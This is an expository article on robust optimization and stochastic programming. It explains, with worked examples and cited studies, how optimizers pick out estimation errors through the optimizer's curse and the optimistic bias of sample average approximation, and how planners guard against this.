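# Robust Optimization and Stochastic Programming against Solutions That Exploit Parameter Error

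## Decisions computed from estimated numbers

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best decision that a set of rules permits. Robust optimization and stochastic programming are the branches that deal with uncertain data, such as prices, yields, demands or travel times that a planner has to estimate before acting. Both developed within operations research, which applies mathematics to planning, production and logistics. They address the problem that a decision that is best for the estimates may be poor for the true values, or impossible to carry out. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) point out in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* that even small changes in the parameters often leave a computed solution infeasible, far from the best, or both.

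### A linear program solved by hand

A workshop makes two paints, gloss and matt. Each week it has 100 kilograms of resin and 80 hours of machine time. A drum of gloss takes 2 kilograms of resin and 1 hour of machine time, and earns 30 dollars in profit. A drum of matt takes 1 kilogram and 1 hour, and earns 20 dollars. The workshop can sell everything it makes, including fractions of a drum.

The decision variables are the quantities that the workshop controls: g drums of gloss and m drums of matt. The objective is the quantity that it wants to make as large as possible, here the profit 30g + 20m. (Optimization texts usually minimize a cost. Maximizing a profit comes to the same thing with the sign changed.) The constraints are the conditions that every plan must meet:

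- resin: 2g + m ≤ 100
- machine time: g + m ≤ 80
- no negative amounts: g ≥ 0 and m ≥ 0

A plan that meets all the constraints is a feasible solution, and a feasible solution with the best objective value is an optimal solution. The objective and the constraints here only multiply each variable by a fixed number and add up the results, so the problem is a linear program. A linear program is the problem of finding the x that minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, and the numbers in c, A and b are its data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that George Dantzig, whose 1947 simplex algorithm solves linear programs, is commonly credited with founding modern optimization.

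On a chart of gloss against matt, the feasible plans fill a four-sided area. One corner is where the resin and machine-time limits cross. Subtracting g + m = 80 from 2g + m = 100 gives g = 20 there, so m = 60.

| Corner (gloss, matt) | Resin left (kg) | Hours left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 50, 0 | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 20, 60 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 0, 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 |

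The best corner is 20 drums of gloss and 60 of matt, and no plan inside the area beats it. All plans that earn the same profit, such as 1,200 dollars, lie on one straight line. A higher profit moves that line outward, parallel to itself, until it last touches the feasible area at a corner or along a whole edge. If gloss earned 40 dollars, for example, every plan on the edge between (20, 60) and (50, 0) would earn the maximum of 2,000 dollars. The ends of that edge are corners, so a corner would still be among the best plans.

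The same holds with thousands of variables. From any plan that is not a corner, the planner can move a little both forwards and backwards along some line without breaking a constraint. A linear objective either improves in one of these directions or stays the same in both, so the planner can move without loss until another constraint stops the movement, and repeat this until reaching a corner. According to the *Week 2 Lecture Notes* of an MIT optimization course, some corner is optimal if the feasible set is not empty and contains no complete straight line, unless the objective can improve without limit. Banning negative amounts is enough to exclude such lines.

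A constraint is binding, or has no slack, when a plan uses up exactly what it allows. The course chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* proves that a corner in a problem with n variables is a feasible point where n independent constraints bind. The optimal paint plan uses all the resin and machine time. This is harmless if the estimated numbers are right, but an error in them can mean that the plan needs more resin or machine time than is available.

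### Where the numbers come from

The workshop's 2 kilograms and 30 dollars are estimates. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, attributes data errors to forecasts of things that do not exist yet, such as next month's demand, to measurements of limited accuracy, and to decisions carried out inexactly. An inexact decision has the same effect as an error in the data. For example, making 1% too much gloss uses as much resin as making the planned amount with a resin coefficient 1% higher. In Nemirovski's example of a ten-ring antenna, the computed settings send 85% of the energy into the desired cone, but random errors of at most 0.01% in those settings cut the average share to about 16%.

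The nominal problem is the optimization problem with every uncertain number replaced by its best estimate, and its optimal solution is the nominal solution. Parameter error is the difference between a number in the model and its true value.

Some uncertain numbers are fixed but unknown, while others vary by nature. The amount of resin a recipe needs is fixed, and careful weighing can determine it. Demand for paint changes from week to week, however well the workshop knows its market. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatory. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

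In practice, random variation and estimation error usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind varies naturally, and engineers estimate its long-run statistics from limited records, so their description of the variation also contains errors. The paper also analyzes a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If both follow normal distributions, the structure fails with a probability of about 0.27%. With an average strength of 45, the same formula gives about 1%, although the amount of random variation is unchanged.

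The error bar on an estimated rate measures ignorance of the rate and shrinks as observations accumulate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that people sometimes mistake it for a measure of randomness. Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory also depends on the modeler. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. A die roll, for example, counts as random only because nobody tracks the throw in enough detail to predict it.

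Suppose the workshop's profit on gloss varies from week to week around a true average of 30 dollars. The nominal plan then earns 1,800 dollars a week on average, and no other fixed plan has a better average, because total profit is linear in the profit on gloss. If the true figure is instead a steady 10 dollars, the plan earns less than expected by the same amount every week. Variation in a constraint does more harm than variation in the profit. If the resin need varies evenly around 2 kilograms, the workshop runs short in half of all weeks, even with a perfect estimate of the average.

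### Disappointment, regret and broken constraints

Suppose the workshop commits to the nominal plan of 20 and 60 drums, and the true profit on a drum of gloss turns out to differ from 30. Disappointment is the gap between the chosen solution's estimated value and its true value, while regret is the gap between its true value and that of the solution that is actually best.

| True profit per drum of gloss | Nominal plan delivers | Truly best plan (gloss, matt) | Best plan delivers | Disappointment | Regret |
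|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 20, 60 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1,700 | 20, 60 | 1,700 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 0, 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 200 |
| 45 | 2,100 | 50, 0 | 2,250 | −300 | 150 |

If gloss earns 25 dollars, the workshop earns less than it expected, but no other plan would have done better. The same corner stays optimal as long as gloss earns between 20 and 40 dollars, so an error within that range makes the forecast wrong without changing the best plan. If gloss earns 45 dollars, the workshop earns more than it expected, but a different plan would have earned even more. Unlike disappointment, regret is never negative. It is also harder to notice, because the workshop can see disappointment in its accounts at the end of the week but can only find regret by solving the problem again with the true numbers.

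A simple identity links the two:

disappointment = (promised value − best attainable value) + regret

With a true profit of 10 dollars, the promised profit exceeded the best attainable profit by 200 dollars, the regret is another 200, and the disappointment is their sum, 400. Good and bad surprises generally do not cancel over many decisions, because an optimizer tends to select options whose estimates are too favourable. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

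An error in a constraint, unlike an error in a profit, can make the plan impossible to carry out. If the profits are right but a drum of gloss needs 2.1 kilograms of resin instead of the 2 in the model, the plan needs 42 + 60 = 102 kilograms. The workshop has only 100, so the plan has a constraint violation of 2 kilograms. The workshop might respond by making two fewer drums of matt, which lowers the profit to 1,760 dollars. Such a repair, made after the true numbers are known, is an example of recourse. The best plan for the true resin need would have earned about 1,782 dollars, so the disappointment is 40 dollars and the regret is about 22.

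If the estimate is off by the same amount in the other direction, and gloss needs only 1.9 kilograms, the workshop has 2 kilograms of resin left over but still earns only the 1,800 dollars it planned on. If both cases are equally likely, it earns 1,780 dollars on average, less than planned, even though the average resin need equals the estimate. The plan also uses all the machine time, so it can fail if that estimate is too low. If the errors in resin use and machine time are independent and equally likely to go either way, the workshop can carry out the plan unchanged only one time in four.

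*Robust linear Optimization*, a chapter by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in the MOSEK solver manual, describes a drug maker in the same position. Under the nominal plan, the company buys a single raw material and uses all of its active agent, for a predicted profit of $8,820. The true content of the agent is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below the estimate. If it is above, profit stays the same because the plan doesn't use the surplus. If it is below, the company must cut output by 2%, and profit drops to about $6,900 because it is a small difference between large revenues and large costs. The average profit is about $7,850, 11% less than predicted.

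Small errors also matter in practical problems. NETLIB is a public collection of linear programs, mostly from real applications, on which developers test their solvers. One constraint in its problem PILOT4 requires a sum to reach about 23.4. In the solution reported by the commercial solver CPLEX, the sum consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that total about −104,935. The coefficients of the negative terms, such as 15.79081, look like measurements that hardly anyone could know to seven digits. If they are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall by about 105, or four and a half times the required total. Nemirovski drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of them, and the average shortfall, counting the cases without one as zero, was 125% of the requirement. In 13 of 90 NETLIB problems, errors of only 0.01% broke some constraint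 by more than 50%. A planner cannot tell from the optimal value alone whether a given problem is this fragile.

### The protections and their origins

Stochastic programming uses a probability distribution for the uncertain numbers and picks the decision with the best expected value, often allowing for corrective decisions, called recourse, in later stages. Robust optimization requires the plan to remain feasible for every value in a chosen uncertainty set. A chance constraint allows the plan to fail with at most a stated probability, such as one week in twenty. Distributionally robust optimization treats the distribution as unknown and picks the decision with the best expected value under the worst distribution in a chosen set.

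Protecting a plan against parameter error usually lowers its computed value. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski require the drug maker's plan to hold for every agent content within the stated margins, the company switches to a raw material that costs slightly more per gram of agent but whose agent content varies by only 0.5%. The computed profit falls from $8,820 to $8,295, but the company can rely on the lower figure as long as the margins are right, and it is more than the nominal plan earns on average.

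These ideas are nearly as old as linear programming. Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale independently introduced stochastic programs in 1955. Dantzig's paper, *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, divides activities into stages, so that the planner fixes only the first-stage quantities at the outset and chooses the later ones after the random demands have occurred. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn and colleagues report that this work is commonly credited as the start of distributionally robust optimization. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959, after work on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. Madansky's *Methods of solution of linear programs under uncertainty* (1961) compared replacing the uncertain numbers with their expected values, replacing them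 with pessimistic estimates, and recasting the problem in two stages.

Set-based robust optimization began with Soyster (1973), who let the data of a linear program range over convex sets. According to Nemirovski, researchers then ignored the idea for more than two decades. Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors, along with Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, revived it in the late 1990s. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) showed that for ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, several important classes of robust problems are exactly or approximately tractable. Bertsimas and colleagues also credit the revival to better computers and fast interior-point methods, which had by then made it practical to solve the larger convex problems that robust formulations produce.

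## Why an optimizer picks out the errors in its data

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. Optimization can turn even unbiased errors into systematic harm in two ways. First, a plan with an unusually high estimated value often owes part of that value to a favourable error. Second, a plan that uses up a resource exactly fails as soon as the true need exceeds the estimate.

The paint workshop shows the first effect. Suppose a drum of gloss truly earns 30 dollars, but the manager's estimate is equally likely to be 10 or 50. With an estimate of 10, the workshop makes only matt. It expects 1,600 dollars and earns 1,600, because the wrong estimate doesn't affect the earnings from matt. With an estimate of 50, it makes 50 drums of gloss, expects 2,500 dollars and earns 1,500. The two errors are equal and opposite, but the disappointment is zero in one case and 1,000 dollars in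 the other. The plan relies heavily on a product that the manager overrates and drops one that the manager underrates, so underrating a product never produces an unexpected gain to offset the disappointment from overrating it.

### A proof for any number of options

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this happens in general. Let n options have fixed true values μ₁, …, μₙ and unbiased estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Call the option with the highest estimate s (for selected) and the option with the highest true value t. Then

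V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_t ≥ V_t − μ_t

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than t, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. The left-hand side is the disappointment. The right-hand side averages zero because t does not depend on the errors and its estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is strictly positive if the errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than t.

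The selected option s depends on the errors, so unbiased estimates for every option do not give an unbiased estimate for the selected one. The middle term is the estimated value of s minus the best attainable value, and its average is the optimistic bias. The left-hand side exceeds the middle term by the regret, μ_t − μ_s. The proof does not require the estimates to be independent, normally distributed or equally precise. For costs, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

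### How large the disappointment is

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their first example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and it is too high seven times in eight, because all three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight. Since the options are equally good, the planner has no reason to regret the choice, and any disappointment comes entirely from the error in the estimate.

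The overestimate scales with the noise. If three projects are each worth 1,800 dollars and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the selected project has an estimated value of 1,885 dollars on average.

More options make the disappointment larger. If F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is at most v, the probability that all n independent estimates are at most v is F(v)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. High values of the maximum therefore become more likely. Ben-Haim reprints Smith and Winkler's results for equal options:

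| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Going from one option to two raises the highest estimate more, on average, than going from four to ten. A new option raises the maximum only if its estimate exceeds all the others, which becomes less likely as the number of options grows.

Equal options are the worst case. When the true values lie further apart, the planner more often selects the best option, whose estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but their simulation contained an error, which a consultant named Tim Nieman pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, replaced the disappointment figures:

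| Separation Δ | Chance of selecting the best option | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The withdrawn figures seem to omit regret. At a separation of 2, the planner selects a wrong option 8% of the time, nearly always the middle one, which loses 2. The average regret is therefore 0.16, exactly the difference between the two figures. The same subtraction gives a regret of about 0.32 at a separation of 1. Regret is zero when the options are equal and small when they are very different, so it is largest somewhere in between, where mistakes are fairly common and the loss from each is fairly large.

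How often the planner selects the best option depends only on the ratio of separation to noise. Doubling the noise at a separation of 2 therefore gives the same situation as a separation of 1 with the original noise, except that every number is doubled. The expected disappointment rises about fivefold, from 0.21 to 1.08.

Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. Suppose two options are equally good, each estimate is equally likely to be 100 dollars too high or too low, and the planner selects the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, the selected estimate is too high three times in four, and the average disappointment is 50 dollars. If both errors always go the same way, the selected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the average disappointment is zero. If they always go opposite ways, the planner always selects the overestimated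 option and is disappointed by 100 dollars. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be common in practice. For example, all plans for developing an oil field may depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds.

An optimizer that ignores the precision of its estimates also tends to favour the options the planner knows least about. If three or more equally good options have normally distributed estimates of different precision, the least precise estimate is the most likely to be the highest. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value.

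Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. In his example, a planner may face any of several situations and in each would pick whichever of two actions has the higher estimated payoff. Averaging the estimated payoffs of the chosen actions over the situations overstates the plan's value, because the selection biases the forecast upward in every situation. Averaging over more decisions makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias.

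### The same effect in investment and bidding

Researchers had described the effect well before it had this name. K. C. Brown explained in a 1974 note on capital investment projects that the revenue forecasts of adopted projects look too optimistic afterwards because firms do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. Harrison and March (1984) introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the outcome and the estimate. The winner's curse in auctions has a similar structure. If several contractors estimate the cost of the same job with some error, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the contract.

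The best-known account in finance concerns mean-variance optimization, which picks a portfolio by weighing its expected return against the variance of that return. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) says the method's major problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of input errors. Without further constraints, it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset. The textbook chapter *Error Maximization* explains that the optimizer puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated or whose risks and correlations the investor has underestimated. Adding more asset classes usually makes the problem worse.

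Researchers dispute how much this costs investors. The same chapter lists as a fallacy the claim that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors. Mark Kritzman (2006) called "error maximization" hype, based on one example with nearly identical expected returns and another with very different ones. In a reply, Michaud reports that the optimized portfolios in both examples did worse on average than equal weighting when tested on new data. Smith and Winkler's simulation suggests that two such examples are a mild test, because regret is smallest when the options are either nearly equal or very different. Even in those cases the forecast can be badly wrong, and it is worst when the options are equal.

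### Broken constraints in 90 linear programs

An optimizer also picks out errors in the constraints. Suppose three recipes for gloss each truly need 2 kilograms of resin per drum, and the workshop's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 kilograms. The optimizer picks the recipe with the lowest estimate, which averages about 1.915 kilograms. At that rate, 100 kilograms of resin should be enough for about 52 drums, but 52 drums need about 104 kilograms. The plan runs short seven times in eight, compared with half the time for a recipe picked at random.

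Even without such selection, a plan that leaves no slack is vulnerable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how much this matters on 90 problems from the NETLIB collection. They treated all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, along with any inequality coefficient equal to a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, such as 1 or 0.25, and treated the rest as uncertain (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002, *Robust optimization*). This choice makes the test lenient, since almost any error in an equality constraint would cause the plan to violate it.

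They then solved each problem with CPLEX, applied random errors of up to 0.01% to the uncertain coefficients, and checked whether the solution still met the constraints. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that in 13 problems some constraint was violated by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in six of these problems and reached 210,000% in PILOT4.

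PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. In constraint 372, terms of about 105,000 nearly cancel. Errors of 0.1% can violate this constraint by as much as about 450% of its right-hand side. When the errors were random and no larger than 0.1%, the violation still exceeded 150% in 18% of draws.

The published accounts of this constraint differ. The 2002 paper attributes the 450% violation to errors of 0.01%, and it has "at most 150%" where the Ben-Tal and Nemirovski table of 2000 has more than 150%. Both look like mistakes. The worst violation grows in proportion to the error, so errors of 0.01% could cause a violation of only about 45%. Ben-Tal and colleagues define the average violation so that draws without a violation count as zero, but on that definition the coefficients and solution they print imply an average of about 63%, not 125%. The figure of 125% fits an average over only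 the draws in which the constraint fails.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski repaired the solutions by computing new ones that stay feasible for all errors in a chosen set. They tried two shapes of set and got similar results. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective value by more than 1%, so the fragile solutions had gained at most 1% by leaving no margin. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski conclude that protection barely affects the objective value, provided that the errors are not too large. With errors of 1%, severe violations appeared in 27 of the 90 problems, and some of the repaired solutions had objective values up to 10% worse.

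The NETLIB results show that very small errors can ruin the solutions of realistic problems, and that there are often nearly equally good solutions without this weakness. The rate of 13 in 90 is not an estimate of how often industrial plans fail, because NETLIB is a collection for testing solvers.

### Whether the optimizer exploits anything

An optimizer exploits the errors in its data only in a figurative sense, because it can't distinguish them from the true values. A linear programming solver has only the numbers in c, A and b, and it would return the same plan if those numbers were exact. Its only goal is the model's objective. The proof of the optimizer's curse assumes nothing about motives or how the solver searches, so a clerk who reads down a list and picks the highest estimate gets the same average disappointment.

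In the NETLIB experiment, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew the random errors after CPLEX had fixed the solution, so the solver could not have selected for them either. The violations come from missing slack and from large terms that nearly cancel. In real use, the errors are already in the data when the solver runs, and selection can add to the damage, as it does with the three resin recipes. "Exploit" fairly describes the outcome, because the plan depends on errors in its favour, but the cause is selection.

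The forecast for the selected option stays unbiased on average if the errors don't influence the choice. Suppose the workshop's estimate for gloss is equally likely to be 25 or 35 dollars, and 20 drums of gloss and 60 of matt is the best plan either way. The forecast is then 1,700 or 1,900 dollars and the plan earns 1,800, so the errors cancel on average. They also cancel if every option's estimate is off by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. If errors did influence the choice, a new estimate of the selected option from fresh data is unbiased, because the new errors played no part in the selection.

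Errors in constraints do harm more easily than errors in the objective, because they can make a plan infeasible even when they did not influence its choice. They are harmless if the plan leaves enough slack to absorb them, or if they affect only products that the plan leaves out.

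## The optimistic bias of sample average approximation

In many problems, planners want the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let F(x, ξ) be the cost of decision x when the random quantities, such as next month's demands, take the values ξ. The expected cost is E F(x, ξ), where E denotes the average over the distribution of ξ. Planners can rarely compute this average exactly. For example, if 100 independent demands can each take two values, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, or scenarios.

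Sample average approximation (SAA) replaces the expected cost by the average cost over n scenarios and minimizes that average. The scenarios may be historical records or random draws from a known distribution. The true optimal value v* and its SAA estimate v̂ₙ are

v* = min over x of E F(x, ξ)

v̂ₙ = min over x of (1/n) [F(x, ξ₁) + … + F(x, ξₙ)]

For a decision fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost. But its minimum over all feasible decisions, v̂ₙ, is too low on average because of the optimizer's curse.

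### Two theorems about the bias

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs*, prove that E v̂ₙ ≤ v*. The argument is the same as for the optimizer's curse. A truly optimal decision x* is also feasible in the SAA problem, so v̂ₙ is at most the sample average cost of x*, whose expected value is v*. The optimistic bias here is v* − E v̂ₙ.

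They also prove that the bias never grows when the planner adds independent scenarios. Leaving out each of n + 1 scenarios in turn gives n + 1 samples of size n. For any fixed decision, the average cost over all n + 1 scenarios equals the mean of its average costs over these smaller samples. SAA must choose one decision for the full sample but can choose a different one for each smaller sample, so the smaller samples' optimal values average at most v̂ₙ₊₁. Taking expectations gives E v̂ₙ ≤ E v̂ₙ₊₁.

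Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczyński proved this second result independently in *A branch and bound method for stochastic global optimization* (1998). Linderoth, Shapiro and Wright (2002), in *The Empirical Behavior of Sampling Methods for Stochastic Programming*, credit them with the idea of using SAA optimal values as a statistical lower bound on v*.

The proofs do not require a convex or smooth cost, and they allow whole-number decisions, but they assume that sampling affects only the objective. If the planner also estimates a constraint from the sample, the SAA problem may have no feasible solution. This happened in 22 of 100 runs of a small example with 128 scenarios in *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* by Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2017).

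### An example with ten observations

Suppose a planner guesses the value of a random quantity ξ, and the loss from a guess x is the squared error, F(x, ξ) = (x − ξ)². The best guess is the true mean of ξ, and its expected loss is the variance of ξ. If the variance is 100, then v* = 100.

The planner does not know the mean but has ten observations. The SAA solution is the sample mean, which minimizes the average squared distance to the observations. That minimum is 100 × (1 − 1/10) = 90 on average. It is below 100 because the observations lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The sample mean has a variance of 100/10 = 10 around the true mean, so its expected cost on new data is 100 + 10 = 110.

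The average disappointment is therefore 20. Half of it is optimistic bias (100 − 90) and half is regret (110 − 100).

| Observations | SAA optimal value, on average | True cost of the SAA solution, on average | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 99 | 101 | 2 |

A single SAA optimal value can still be too high. If ξ is normally distributed, v̂₁₀ has a standard deviation of about 42 and exceeds 100 in about 35% of samples.

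### How fast the bias shrinks

In this example the bias is 100/n. It shrinks more slowly when several decisions are exactly equally good. Linderoth and colleagues explain this with a limit law from earlier work by Shapiro. For large samples,

√n (v̂ₙ − v*) behaves like the minimum of Y(x) over all truly optimal decisions x,

where each Y(x) is a normal random variable with mean zero and the same variance as F(x, ξ). If only one decision is optimal, the minimum is simply Y(x*), which averages zero. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Optimization via Bootstrap Aggregating*, state this case separately, because it gives an ordinary normal confidence interval for v*. The bias then typically shrinks faster than 1/√n. If several decisions are optimal, the smallest of their errors usually averages less than zero, and the bias is of order 1/√n.

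Suppose a firm compares two suppliers by their average cost over n past orders from each. The costs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 20 dollars. If both suppliers have the same true mean, the lower of the two averages underestimates it by 0.564σ/√n in expectation. The table compares this tie with a case in which one supplier is truly 5 dollars cheaper.

| Orders per supplier | Bias if the suppliers tie | Bias if they differ by 5 dollars |
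|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.49 |
| 16 | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.56 | less than 0.001 |

If the suppliers tie, halving the bias takes four times as many orders. With a true difference of 5 dollars, the bias nearly vanishes once the sample is large enough to identify the cheaper supplier. The guessing example lies in between, with a bias that shrinks like 1/n, because it has a single best guess but guesses arbitrarily close to it are almost as good.

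Options with nearly equal average costs behave like ties until the sample is large enough to distinguish them. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (RoyChowdhury and Lam, 2026) uses a test problem with ten options whose costs have a standard deviation of 1. Five options cost 0 on average and the other five cost 0.1. Even with 200 observations, the difference between two sample averages has a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the true difference, so the worse options still add to the bias.

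*Central Limit Theorems for Sample Average Approximations in Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) extends this kind of limit theory to problems in which the planner makes decisions in several stages.

### A telecommunications network with 10⁷⁰ scenarios

SSN is a standard test problem in network design. The owner of a network decides how much capacity to add to each of 89 links, within a budget, before knowing the demand between 86 pairs of points. The owner wants to minimize the expected number of unserved requests. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible combinations of demands.

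Mak and colleagues solved 30 independent SAA problems with 1,000 scenarios each, and the optimal values averaged 9.22. They then averaged the 30 solutions into one candidate plan, which cost an average of 9.98 on 100,000 fresh scenarios. Linderoth and colleagues later estimated the true optimum at about 9.90. By that estimate, optimistic bias made the SAA average about 0.68, or 7%, too low, and the plan was nearly optimal, with a regret of only about 0.08.

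Linderoth and colleagues solved SSN about ten times at each of several sample sizes, drawing the scenarios either independently at random or by Latin hypercube sampling. For a sample of n scenarios, Latin hypercube sampling divides the probability range of each demand into n equal slices, draws one value from each slice and combines the values of different demands at random, so that the sample covers the range of each demand evenly. The table gives the average SAA optimal value with its 95% margin, and the average true cost of the solutions, calculated from the individual results.

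| Scenarios | Random: SAA value | Random: true cost | Latin hypercube: SAA value | Latin hypercube: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.11 ± 1.23 | 14.57 | 10.10 ± 0.81 | 12.05 |
| 100 | 7.66 ± 1.31 | 12.42 | 8.90 ± 0.36 | 11.13 |
| 500 | 8.54 ± 0.34 | 10.56 | 9.87 ± 0.22 | 10.17 |
| 1,000 | 9.31 ± 0.23 | 10.13 | 9.83 ± 0.29 | 10.03 |
| 5,000 | 9.98 ± 0.21 | 9.95 | 9.84 ± 0.10 | 9.93 |

With 50 random scenarios, the plans seemed to cost 4.11 on average but really cost 14.57. Bias accounts for about 5.8 of this disappointment and regret for about 4.7. Between 50 and 1,000 scenarios, the bias falls roughly tenfold, to about 0.6, which is between the 4.5-fold fall that a rate of 1/√n would give and the 20-fold fall that a rate of 1/n would give. With 5,000 scenarios, any remaining bias is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

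In SSN, many different plans have nearly equal objective values, which helps explain its large bias. All ten plans from Latin hypercube samples of 5,000 scenarios had objective values between 9.90 and 9.95, but the six that Linderoth and colleagues compared differed from one another by 13 to 31 units of capacity.

Latin hypercube sampling reduces the bias by making the sample averages less noisy, which leaves SAA fewer errors to select from. For SSN, the average optimal value with 500 scenarios was already close to 9.90. The drop from 10.10 to 8.90 between 50 and 100 scenarios is consistent with the theorem that the bias never grows, because that theorem requires independent scenarios and the margins are also wide.

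The improvement was much larger in the four other test problems. The next table gives the 95% margins on the average SAA value with 1,000 scenarios.

| Problem | Approximate optimum | Margin, random | Margin, Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20term (positioning trucks) | 254,310 | 234 | 95 |
| gbd (assigning aircraft to routes) | 1,655.6 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| LandS (investing in power plants) | 225.6 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
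| SSN (network capacity) | 9.90 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| storm (scheduling cargo flights) | 15,498,700 | 4,847 | 149 |

For gbd, every Latin hypercube sample of 100 or more scenarios gave the same optimal value. The method requires control over how the scenarios are generated, so it cannot help a planner who has only a fixed set of historical records.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest check is to evaluate the chosen solution on fresh scenarios, which gives an unbiased estimate of its true cost.

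If the planner uses the new sample to pick the best of several candidates, the winner needs another fresh evaluation. Linderoth and colleagues tested nine to twelve solutions for each problem and sample size, and selected the one with the lowest estimated cost. In 22 of the 25 cases, the winner's cost in their summary is higher than the estimate used to select it, apparently because they evaluated it again. For gbd with 5,000 scenarios, the winner's estimated cost was 1,653.98 at selection, which is below the true optimum of about 1,655.6, and 1,656.40 in the summary.

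A fresh sample measures the cost of the chosen solution rather than the optimal cost v*. Guigues and colleagues tested a standard confidence interval for v* that is centered on the fresh cost estimate. In a problem with 100 decision variables, an interval that was supposed to contain v* in 90% of runs did so in only 46% with 100 scenarios and 85% with 10,000. One reason is that the center is too high by the regret. Their own intervals, which do not rely on large samples, always contained v* but were about 30 times as wide with 100 scenarios.

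Mak and colleagues combine two estimates to find out how far a candidate is from the optimum. The candidate's average objective value on fresh scenarios estimates an upper bound on v*. The average SAA optimal value over many independent batches estimates a lower bound. The difference between them estimates an upper bound on the candidate's regret, or optimality gap. For SSN the estimated gap was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1.09.

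Linderoth and colleagues list three sources of error in such an estimate: noise in the upper bound, noise in the lower bound, and the optimistic bias. More test scenarios and more batches reduce the noise, but only larger batches or better sampling reduce the bias. On average, the estimated gap exceeds the true regret by the amount of the bias, so a small gap is good evidence for a solution, but a large one may only mean that the batches were too small.

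Mak and colleagues narrowed the interval by using common random numbers, comparing the candidate in each batch with the batch's own optimal solution on the same scenarios. A batch with unusually high demand raises both costs, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. The difference also cannot be negative, because no solution beats the optimal one on its own batch. For SSN, the interval shrank to between 0 and 0.77. Without common random numbers, an interval this narrow would have needed about 17 times as many samples. For a vehicle-allocation problem, the factor was about 4,100. The method does not remove the bias, so the estimated gap for SSN was still 0.69.

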